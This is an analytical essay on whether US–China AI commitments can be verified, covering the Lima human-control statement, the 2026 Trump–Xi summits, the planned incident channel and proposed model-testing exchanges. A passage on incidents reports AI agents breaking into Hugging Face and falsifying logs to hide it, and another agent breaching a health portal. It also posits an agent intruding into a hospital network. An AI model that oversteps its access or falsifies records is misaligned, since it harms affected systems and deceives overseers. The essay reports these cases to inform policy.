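Stewart connected definitions with verification when she talked about outer space. Russia and China had long promoted a treaty against placing weapons in space, but there was no accepted definition of a space weapon and no way to verify compliance. The United States had instead asked countries to give up one specific activity, destroying satellites in tests of ground-launched missiles. Other countries can see the missile launch and the resulting debris, so Stewart considered that commitment "to a large degree verifiable". She hoped that agreement on visible conduct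 would eventually lead to binding law.

Stewart's feasibility argument was against badly designed treaties, not all treaties on new technology. Her office wanted to find out first what was "possible, verifiable, and achievable". Applied to AI, her method would mean starting with something that other countries can observe, such as the construction of very large data centres. The administration instead sought a promise from China to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions, which is about as hard for other countries to observe as an AI commitment can be.

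On 2 May 2024, her deputy, Paul Dean, made the public appeal for China and Russia to match the American pledge that a decision to use nuclear weapons "would only be made by a human being", as Fox News quoted him. According to The News, he thought a matching statement would be very welcome "in a P5 context", meaning among the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In these remarks, Dean made none of the three arguments. He asked China to join a norm and did not suggest that anyone would check whether it complied.

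Dean was familiar with stricter arrangements. The agenda for the same briefing included concerns about compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has international inspectors, according to the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024).

The State Department was much more sceptical when China proposed a declaration of its own, a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Stewart asked how China could have such a policy "if you just declare it" while everything it was building seemed inconsistent with it. She cited the growth of China's arsenal and its preparations for launch on warning, which means firing missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. She was willing to discuss the idea, but she plainly distrusted China's promise, and she based that distrust on things American analysts could see.

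A Chinese declaration about AI would be worth more than a promise on first use, largely because the United States would not have to change its own policy in return. Washington had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control. A mutual promise on first use would have changed American policy, which keeps that option open. The United States would therefore have given something up if China lied about first use, but would be no worse off if China lied about human control, provided the United States stayed vigilant. American officials also had visible reasons to doubt China on first use and no comparable evidence for doubting it on human control.

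The two positions are therefore consistent only because the administration did not need to rely on the AI promise. The nuclear treaties had a much stronger basis, since each side limited its own forces partly because it could check the other's.

### What Washington could see if China broke the Lima commitment

At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, China declined to sign a non-binding text that called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months later, Xi affirmed the narrower principle that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

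Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the negotiations, which took more than a year, in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He wrote that the Chinese government was generally suspicious of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a bilateral agreement would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. If so, agreeing to the statement put China at a small political disadvantage, which is some reason to take the statement seriously. But China may have accepted that disadvantage to improve relations with Washington, and the statement does not show how China has designed its command system.

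Suppose China later linked its early-warning sensors to software that could order a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were dead or out of reach. American satellites could photograph the radars and missile silos, and might detect that the missiles were being kept at higher readiness. Stewart said outside observers were already watching China develop the ability to launch on warning. Launching on warning is compatible with the Lima statement as long as a person gives the order, but it leaves that person only minutes to decide, which makes automation more tempting. The United States could therefore see growing pressure on China to break the promise without being able to tell whether it had done so.

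The Lima statement, unlike New START, contains no quantity that intelligence analysts could estimate. Russia had suspended its participation in New START by the time Stewart gave her interview, and the United States could no longer carry out the treaty's verification procedures. American intelligence agencies still judged that Russia had stayed within the limits at the end of 2023, though Stewart admitted that they were less confident than before. They could make that judgment because the treaty limits weapons, which analysts can try to count from a distance.

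An informant or an intercepted message might reveal the software. Washington would then have to choose between publishing the evidence, which could expose its source, and raising the matter privately. New START had a commission where either side could bring concerns about compliance, until Russia stopped it from meeting. The Lima statement set up nothing similar. Biden and Xi had agreed at Woodside that either could telephone the other about any concern, but there was no agreed procedure for settling a dispute raised in such a call.

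This is a serious problem for Fick's argument about norms. In September 2024 the United States could point to the public fact that China had not signed in Seoul. Once Xi had affirmed the principle, Washington could no longer accuse China of not accepting the norm and would need proof that China was secretly violating it. The commitment may still help inside China, for example by letting an officer who opposes automation cite Xi's statement, but Americans would be unlikely to learn of that either.

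There is slightly better evidence that the norm has lasted, at least as a subject of diplomacy. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi returned to human control when they met in November 2026, although a president from the other party had negotiated the original statement. It is not known whether the norm has affected any weapon.

The evidence that commitments open channels of communication is also mixed. In Geneva, the two delegations discussed their "respective approaches to AI safety and risk management", according to an American summary quoted in the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*. The Americans complained about Chinese "misuse" of AI, and the Chinese about restrictions on computer hardware exports. The day before the talks, an American spokesperson would not confirm that nuclear command would be a priority.

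In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the choice of delegates for the talks' drift into politics and trade. The United States sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Sullivan conceded that the session produced no significant results, though he said the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. By 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander were writing about the need to restart the dialogue, so the channel had not lasted, although the two governments had managed to agree on the Lima wording after a longer negotiation.

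The remaining reason, that the agreement required little of the United States, is the strongest of the three. The United States was already keeping humans in control, and Sullivan's account mentions no American concession in exchange for China's statement. The Lima statement also left a later president free to change American policy. On the day of the Woodside summit, Senator Edward Markey had made the same point about anything Xi told Biden there. The main danger is that officials might treat the statement as information about Chinese forces. The administration's argument did not justify an American planner assuming, because Xi had said so, that a Chinese officer would always have to approve a launch.

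### What they have said since leaving office

Sullivan, now a professor at Harvard, has since argued himself that an AI agreement would be hard to verify. He wrote that verification is "more vexing" for AI than for nuclear weapons because missiles and warheads have detectable signatures, while algorithms are much harder to count, and working out everything a particular algorithm can do is harder still. He repeated the point in a television interview in February 2026, PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), saying that inspections and overflights had made nuclear agreements much easier to verify.

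His essay lists other differences from nuclear arms control that would complicate verification, although he does not present them as verification problems. The same AI model can help with scientific research and with an attack, so a verifier could not treat possession of the model as a violation, whereas nuclear inspectors have a fairly clear line between power stations and weapons. Competing private companies develop AI in the United States, so any inspection of American AI would have to include those companies, whose interests may differ from the government's.

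Sullivan still argues that governments should start talking about AI immediately, because they took years to devise the verification methods of nuclear arms control. He told PBS that the talks should be as serious, technical and sustained as those of the Cold War. He doubted that a copy of the International Atomic Energy Agency would suit such a general technology, but he wanted a new international institution to deal with AI risks, with companies and civil society taking part.

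His comparison also leaves out computing power, the part of AI that is easiest to count. In the same interview he called it the single most important ingredient of the AI revolution and defended the Biden administration's controls on selling advanced chips to China. A limit on training compute would avoid some of the difficulty he describes, because verifiers could count chips without knowing everything a model could do. His objection is much stronger against a promise about a model's abilities or uses, such as the Lima commitment.

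Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, has said more than Sullivan about what an agreement should do. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as wanting talks to aim for AI safety agreements that would probably place "some constraints on China's development of AI", along with "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He also wants tighter export controls, to keep the American lead as large as possible, and would keep those controls out of the safety talks. McGuire therefore shares the aim behind the race argument but rejects its conclusion that the United States should accept no limits.

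Mutual constraints would make verification important immediately. If the United States held back some of its own development in return for Chinese restraint, it would be relying on China more than it did at Lima. The quoted passages do not propose a way to check compliance, which would be much harder if the agreement limited what models can do rather than how much computing is used to train them.

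MacCarthy and Schonander think McGuire is asking for too much. They want the two governments to exchange technical knowledge about a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks and help with making biological weapons. Experts would compare how they test models before release and how they control them. Neither side would adopt a safeguard in return for a concession from the other. Agreements on red lines might follow, but only after the exchanges restored a minimum of trust.

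The Brookings paper offers the Lima statement as a possible model. It argues that the statement was not a formal agreement, because each government already thought human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons was a good idea and neither made its own restraint depend on the other's. On this reading, only the timing and setting of the announcement were negotiable. Sullivan described the statement more strongly to PBS, as an agreement that both countries would ensure "as a matter of policy" that AI never made that decision. The published wording fits the Brookings reading better, since it affirms a need and does not mention an exchange of obligations. But that reading does not easily explain why timing and setting alone would have taken a year to settle, and outsiders cannot know whether China had already adopted the policy.

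Parallel action of this kind largely removes the need for verification. If American companies test their models for dangerous biological knowledge because that protects Americans, the tests remain worthwhile even if China secretly skips its own. But this approach limits governments to steps they would be willing to take alone. If each fears that slowing down would let the other pull ahead, exchanging test methods will not persuade either to slow down, and they would need a mutual limit and some way to check it.

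McGuire does not seem to expect an agreement soon. After the September 2026 summit set up the incident channel and a further round of talks, he told a panel that these limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, the American broadcaster VOA reported. He said cooperation was harder because China was near enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. His pessimism was about the rivalry between the two countries, and he did not attribute it to difficulty in checking compliance.

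## The Trump administration from January 2025 to April 2026

Biden's officials wanted to talk to China about AI while staying ahead of it. The Trump administration made staying ahead its policy before it held any talks with China about AI. In their most prominent statements, its officials discussed who would win and who should make the rules, but not whether anyone could check whether China kept a promise.

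### The race becomes policy

Vice President JD Vance set out the new position at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said countries would win the AI future by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He added that the United States was the leader in AI and that his administration planned "to keep it that way".

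This is the race argument, though Vance aimed most of it at Europe. *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. Vance also suspected that large companies ask for safety rules to keep out smaller competitors. That is a reasonable worry about licences and paperwork, which burden start-ups most. It applies much less to a high cap on training compute, which would constrain the largest companies and hardly affect anyone else.

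Without naming China, Vance said that some "authoritarian regimes" had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and that working with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". VOA (2025) took this as a warning against the kind of collaboration that Chinese Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing had described at the summit.

Vance clearly distrusted China, but he did not apply that distrust to agreements. His examples were surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, which give a foreign supplier access to the buyer's network. Under a compute cap, each country would keep its own hardware. The closest equivalent to his fear would be Chinese inspectors in an American data centre, and he did not discuss inspections.

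Vance did not reject all international rules, and said the world needed international regimes that foster AI "rather than strangles it". But the United States refused to sign a French-led statement that around 60 other countries joined, and the White House gave no immediate reason, according to NBC News' *Vance warns against 'tightening the screws' on AI in rebuff of Europe*, so the refusal isn't evidence of what the administration thought about verification.

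In July 2025 the administration published America's AI Action Plan, which put the race argument into an official policy document. Its introduction, reproduced in *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated text of the plan by the think tank CNAS, describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The reasoning is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The idea predated the plan, as the USCC had called for a national programme in 2024, and Trump was still talking about racing China in 2026.

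The introduction compares AI to the space race, which the United States won. The comparison supports the race argument less than it seems to, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a limit on what they could do in space while they were still racing to the moon. In 1967, two years before the first moon landing, both signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit.

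The administration also complained in the plan that international bodies had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, but it did not propose leaving them. According to Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, it wanted the United States to take part to "counter Chinese influence", because China might otherwise fill the gap. This worry that China would write the rules is separate from the distrust argument that China would break them, and an official can believe one without the other.

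To hold China back, the administration relied on measures that don't depend on Chinese promises. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, which compares the administration's AI plan with one that China issued the same month, lists tougher enforcement of chip export controls and pressure on allies to match them. These measures suit a government that distrusts China, but Washington still has to find out where the chips go, which is much of the work of verifying a compute cap.

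### Would China pause too?

Two months before the plan, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Vance in Rome and asked whether the American government would be capable of pausing if AI seemed to be getting out of control (*JD Vance on his faith and Trump’s most controversial policies*).

Vance told Douthat that he did not know. He worried that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up at the mercy of Chinese AI, but he did not rule out a pause. Just before the trip, he had argued for staying ahead on The Glenn Beck Program, whose summary of the interview described the matter as one of "life and death". His answer to Douthat was unscripted, so it is weak evidence of policy, but it shows his reasoning better than the Paris speech does.

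Spelled out, the argument against pausing has four steps:

1. The United States pauses its most advanced AI work.
2. China carries on.
3. China catches up and takes the lead.
4. A Chinese lead is worse for Americans than the danger that prompted the pause.

If all four hold, the United States should not pause. Vance raised the possibility and left the conclusion open.

The third step is hard to dispute if the American lead is short. The second is plausible, since a rival's pause is an opportunity, but not certain, because Chinese leaders would also be in danger if AI escaped human control. That danger also weakens the fourth step in the case Douthat asked about, since a Chinese lead would benefit Beijing only if Chinese engineers could keep control of what they built. Vance's worry is therefore less persuasive the clearer the danger is.

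The argument has a larger gap, because it only counts against a pause by one side. If both countries stop, the United States keeps whatever lead it had. China might refuse because a freeze would keep it in second place. But that is an obstacle to reaching an agreement, and American officials could find out how serious it was by asking China.

In a mutual pause, the second step becomes a claim that China would carry on in secret. How much this would matter depends on how quickly the United States found out. A rough calculation, with invented numbers, shows why. Let L be the American lead in months when the pause begins, T the months that China cheats before anyone notices, and s the speed of the secret work as a share of normal speed. Let R be the months the United States needs to restart its own work, during which China develops AI openly at full speed. Then:

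American lead afterwards = L − sT − R

Suppose the lead is six months and restarting takes one.

| Who pauses | What China does | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| United States only, for six months | Carries on at full speed | One month behind |
| Both | Complies | Six months |
| Both | Works in secret at half speed, caught after four months | Three months |
| Both | Works in secret at half speed, caught after a year | One month behind |
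| Both | Works at full speed in a declared data centre, caught after six months | One month behind |

China would need ten undetected months to wipe out the lead at half speed but only five at full speed, so inspectors who visited a declared data centre twice a year might arrive too late. Under the 1970s standard of adequate verification, the test was also whether violations would be detected in time.

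The calculation leaves out some things that favour Vance's side. An American president might hesitate after the first evidence of cheating, and engineers might have moved to other jobs. A pause in training would not stop China from building chip factories, so even if China complied, it could end the pause better equipped than it began. A sceptic could reasonably argue that a mutual pause is too risky until more of the monitoring equipment exists. That argument is about feasibility, however, and anyone making it would have to estimate how long China could hide cheating, not just ask whether China would pause.

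Neither Vance's Paris speech nor the administration's main statement to the United Nations that year considers a mutual pause with checks.

### Kratsios at the Security Council

The UN statement came from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the job Prabhakar held under Biden. When he addressed the Security Council on 24 September 2025, he would almost certainly have been aware of the question of verification, which Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, had raised earlier in the meeting. Bengio told the Council that countries may not trust each other, so any agreements "need to be verifiable". He said engineers were already working on software and hardware to verify them, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*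 (2025).

Kratsios thanked Bengio but did not respond to his point. He listed "so-called existential risk", along with social equity and "climate catastrophism", among the "ideological fixations" that endanger progress. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to want a pause or to ask how one would be verified. Kratsios made neither the feasibility argument nor the distrust argument, and he did not mention China, whose representative had spoken immediately before him.

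Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies, the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports. He preferred to rely on free citizens, cooperating statesmen and sovereign nations, and warned that overregulation would make it more likely that somebody used AI for "tyranny and conquest". The American delegation also criticised the UN's own role that week, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. China had just told the Council that it wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, so the two governments disagreed about the venue before discussing the terms.

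Kratsios did not mention nuclear weapons, even though Secretary-General António Guterres had opened the meeting by insisting that humans must make any decision to use them. He neither repeated nor withdrew the Lima commitment. The Chinese representative called for AI to remain under human control but did not suggest a way to check that either. Kratsios acknowledged that the improper use of AI could "erode deterrence", and responded by promising that the AI the United States used for national security would meet the privacy and civil liberties standards in American law.

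It is debatable how broadly Kratsios's rejection applied. Axios (2025) concluded that the United States might stay out of any global agreement on AI disasters. That fits what Kratsios said about global bodies, but a year later the United States made a bilateral agreement with China on a line for reporting serious AI incidents. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, which noted that the United States was the only country to push back, also saw scepticism of voluntary compacts. That reading goes beyond Kratsios's words, because two governments can make a compact without giving an international body control over anything.

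### Openings before the Beijing summit

The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump proposed to the UN General Assembly that AI be used to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. He did not propose a way to verify an agreement about AI.

The Biological Weapons Convention has never had a verification protocol, so AI could help. Software might, for instance, search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for signs of a weapons programme. But it would still depend on governments for much of its data, and it could not easily distinguish research meant to cure a disease from research meant to spread it. Members would also have to trust the software. China is a member, and it would have good reason to be wary of a system built in America, as it would of monitoring devices in its data centres.

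The proposal is nevertheless hard to reconcile with any claim that AI is too elusive to verify. Biological research shares some of the features that make AI difficult to verify, since the same equipment serves peaceful and military purposes and a dangerous project can fit into a small building. If Trump thought it worth trying to verify a ban on biological weapons, he did not see those features alone as a reason to give up. This does not show that he wanted to try the same with AI, and a system that reads laboratory records would not reveal what a Chinese data centre was computing.

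Kratsios's statement left a smaller opening for an agreement that Washington and Beijing made and policed themselves, as Washington and Moscow did with New START. Such an agreement would pass his test because no international body would be in charge. He also praised the "prudence and cooperation of statesmen" and urged the Council's members to pursue "dealmaking and diplomacy". But he made that appeal straight after describing a programme to export American AI to allies and trading partners, so he was probably thinking of sales rather than an agreement with China.

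He was blunter at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). Unlike in New York, he did not limit his statement to international bodies, but his target was probably the same, because he was speaking before an expected joint statement by the leaders at the summit. Three months before Trump met Xi in Beijing, the administration had ruled out a global AI regulator but not an agreement with China.

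## The Trump administration from the Beijing summit to December 2026

Trump met Xi three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. The meetings produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a plan for an incident channel, and an understanding about military decisions. The dialogue and the channel set no limits, so there is very little to verify. The military understanding does set a limit, but the governments left it out of their written statements.

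### Beijing, May

Trump told reporters on his flight home on 15 May that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together" on AI guardrails. When they asked what kind, he said "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. The two governments had never publicly agreed on what such guardrails would cover. Unnamed senior officials said they were considering regular talks on AI risk, but the summit ended without a schedule, a working group or a signed text.

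Four days later the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit, dated 17 May, opens with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Weeks later, Washington had still issued no statement to match Beijing's on the AI talks, as the Asia Society pointed out in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, so Americans had to rely mostly on a Chinese spokesman to learn what their president had agreed to.

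Both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). This is a promising subject for two rivals, since each would want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists whatever the other did. They would still need checks, because a model stolen from a Chinese laboratory could harm Americans too. Anyone can see when a Chinese company publishes a dangerous model, but poor security inside the company is much harder to see from abroad.

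The administration did insist on checks for chips that week. Just before the summit, it cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the company's best. A laboratory headquartered in the United States had to verify each shipment, and the buyers had to certify that they would not put the chips to military use. The laboratory can confirm which chips are in each shipment, but the certificate is a much weaker check because it is only a promise about what happens after the chips reach China. The administration could still refuse a licence to a company it doubted, but it had no similar leverage over whatever Trump and Xi meant by "guardrails".

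### Who would judge the evidence

Checking an AI agreement would also require American officials who could judge the evidence, and the Asia Society found that no agency was ready to do this. The AI talks grew out of the trade negotiations with China, which Trump had put Bessent in charge of. The Treasury had never had a major role in AI policy, and Bessent's staff was small.

Most of the government's expertise in testing advanced AI models was at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. CAISI could not order companies to do anything, and all its testing agreements with AI companies were voluntary. It was also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government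 carried out a new executive order.

The National Security Agency had far more influence, but it was built to gather intelligence and wasn't an obvious choice for a first meeting with Chinese officials. The National Nuclear Security Administration had the most relevant experience. Since April 2024 it had been testing Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. But nuclear risk was only a small part of what the two governments might discuss.

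The Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and describes a similar one in China. It says the gap could stop an agreement from working even if both presidents wanted one, but does not claim that it matters more than mistrust. The gap is probably easier to fix than mistrust, since Washington could give CAISI more money and legal powers without asking China. Until it does, the United States would struggle to use technical evidence even if China offered it.

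### Washington, September

By July the two governments were planning to hold AI talks before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In public, Trump mostly talked about winning. In August he said at the White House that the United States was "way ahead of number two", meaning China, The Morung Express reported in *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026).

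On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down together and on governments to negotiate with "authoritarian powers" such as China. Trump replied, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and told reporters in Ireland that he wanted to keep the American lead. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also quotes him calling the companies' warnings "a hoax" and saying that robots would not take over the world. If he believed the warnings were a hoax, he had no reason to ask whether a slowdown could be verified.

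David Sacks, who had been Trump's adviser on AI, gave a different reply. He suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors, and told companies that feared their own models to slow down by themselves and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". But Amodei had argued that one company's restraint would not be enough. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. Vance had a similar worry in 2025 about what would happen if the United States paused and China did not. If he was right to worry, a company that followed Sacks's advice would be taking a risk that the vice president would not want the country to take. Sacks might reply that no slowdown is needed, but that is an argument about the danger, not about whether anyone could verify an agreement.

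Just before the summit, Trump wrote that superintelligence, his preferred term for AI, would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also." He was claiming that China agreed with him, so his argument did not rest on distrust of China. Xi sounded more cautious, saying that the two countries had a responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control", according to Mint.

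Bessent had spent part of the previous weekend working on an incident channel with Chinese officials, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House published the result late on 25 September in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, and China's State Council published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

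| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | Both agreed to set up a channel for "SI incidents" | Both agreed to set up a channel for "AI incidents" |

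These differences are small. A meeting in October would have fitted the American wording but not the Chinese. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", yet the State Council used "AI" throughout. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so if anyone took the American term literally, a break-in by an ordinary AI model would not be an "SI incident". The administration uses the term for all AI, so it probably did not intend to exclude such incidents, but a definition would remove the doubt.

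Anyone can check whether the two governments meet and whether they set up the channel. These passages contain nothing else to verify, because they include no limit on AI and neither government promised to use the channel once it exists.

Trump did not present the agreement as a step towards limits. Around the time of the summit, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By 2 October, he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to the headline of The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He had accepted a way for the governments to talk about accidents, but no shared rule to prevent them.

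### How an incident channel would work

When the two governments announced the channel, it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what they would tell each other, Berkowitz noted. Several experts have since described to VOA how it might work. Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, and the agent gets into the computer network of an American hospital. The two sides would need to go through roughly these steps:

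1. The company discovers what its agent has done and tells the Chinese government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks both countries would first need rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents.
2. The government decides whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. Triolo expects the test to include any case where an agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital.
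3. Chinese technical staff notify their American counterparts. They would presumably explain what the agent is doing and whether the company has stopped it. If the incident affected nuclear command systems, the news should quickly reach both presidents, according to Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings.
4. American officials compare the message with the hospital's own records and ask for more information. Later, the two governments could use the SI Dialogue to discuss how to prevent another such incident.

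If the agent looked around the hospital's network without damaging anything, China would have to report it under Triolo's test but probably not under Chan's. A low reporting threshold could overwhelm the staff with minor reports, while a high one could leave Washington uninformed until somebody had been hurt.

The governments also have to decide whether the channel covers deliberate attacks, which Sisson separates from accidents and unexpected behaviour during research. A government might admit to an accident, but it would be very unlikely to admit to an attack it had ordered. It might still use the channel to deny responsibility or blame a criminal group.

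Some of these problems are on the American side. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Bessent was therefore wrong when he told CNBC in November that "any SI-based attack that you see" came from Chinese models, if he meant every attack (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Washington might be the first to have something to report. Garekar noted that the United States had no AI-specific safety law at the time of the summit, so the government would probably have relied on companies to come forward. Even a willing company can be slow to recognize an attack by its own agents. OpenAI's technical report dated the Hugging Face attack to 11 to 13 July, but the company did not work out until 20 July that its agents were the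 likely attackers.

A channel can still reduce the risk of a misreading. Suppose American officials see an attack from Chinese computers and at first think it is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate. The following invented numbers illustrate how a call might change their minds.

| What Washington sees in the first hours | Chance of this after an accident | Chance of this after a deliberate attack | Resulting chance that the attack was deliberate |
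|---|---|---|---|
| China calls and the attack stops | 60% | 10% | 14% |
| China calls and the attack continues | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| China does not call | 20% | 60% | 75% |

The final column is the chance after a deliberate attack divided by the sum of the two chances. If the officials knew that China had called but not whether the attack had stopped, they would put the chance that it was deliberate at 33 per cent. Most of their reassurance comes from seeing the attack stop, which does not require trusting China.

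Silence is more dangerous, because American officials who expected a prompt call would treat it as a sign of hostility. But if Chinese companies were slow to report to Beijing, China too might fail to call after 60 per cent of accidents, and its silence would mean nothing. Opening the channel before both countries have reporting rules could therefore make a crisis slightly worse.

All of this concerns an attack that the United States already knows about, so the channel builds confidence without verifying anything. Washington could eventually do a rough audit. If China had reported seven of ten incidents that Americans had found independently, officials might guess that it was reporting about 70 per cent of incidents that affect foreigners. They would still know nothing about accidents contained within Chinese laboratories.

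Triolo told VOA that how long the channel lasts may depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. A useful report on the hospital attack would show what the agent could do and perhaps how it got in, and an intelligence service could use both. For the same reason, a hospital might not want the American government to share the hospital's records with China.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, suggest learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They think such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. However, China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 to protest Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the officers did not meet again until 2024. An AI channel could also close during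 a crisis, when it would be most useful.

Triolo would like the dialogue to go further and set red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, model theft and autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think that is too ambitious for the next phase. Red lines would also raise the problem of verification again.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

On 10 November, shortly before leaving for Shenzhen, Bessent gave the fullest official account of what Washington wanted from the dialogue, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He was reading prepared remarks, so the speech is better evidence of policy than his later television interview.

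According to The Straits Times, he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The governments had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange "best practices" on "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He said the need to manage new risks would grow as AI advanced, and the two countries would have to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership".

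Bessent then warned that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences between the United States and China". He said their interests and their approaches to challenges would not always coincide. Nathaniel Fick had used a similar phrase in 2023 because he did not expect China to follow international norms. Bessent did not accuse China of breaking agreements in these remarks, and he did not mention verification.

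The exchange on testing is the part of the speech most relevant to verification. If Chinese officials explain how their companies test whether a model can help make a biological weapon, American officials learn something about Chinese methods, but not whether a particular company ran the test or released a model that failed it. An agreed test would still be very useful if the governments later wanted to ban the release of models with certain abilities, because without one they could disagree about whether the same model broke the rule.

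Washington may be unable to share some of the most important tests. Under the executive order of June 2026, AI companies can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before its release, so that security agencies can measure how well it can carry out cyberattacks. The order classifies the test because knowing which results count as dangerous could reveal something about American cyber operations. The Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be easier to begin with, since neither government wants other countries or groups to acquire such weapons. Trump would still have to agree to that exchange, and he has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead in AI with China, according to VOA.

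Bessent was much more specific about trade than about AI. He spoke of tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and of Chinese purchases of American farm products. Customs records would show whether each side had kept those promises. He gave no figure, deadline or definition for AI that an official could later compare with what China had done.

### Shenzhen, November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. The governments did not include this agreement in any written statement after the talks, according to a later VOA report.

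On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a written joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as Anews reported in *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). That declaration repeats an old formula, so it was probably easy to agree on. A sentence about military AI would have needed new wording, and perhaps a definition of which operations are major. Its omission could reflect a disagreement over the words, a shortage of time or a decision to keep the promise vague.

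The Chinese account does not settle whether Xi made the promise Bessent described. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That could include weapons, but Xi had used almost the same words in September, when nobody announced a military agreement. He may have gone further in private, but the public evidence for that comes from the American side. The 2024 Lima statement had firmer support because both governments published the commitment.

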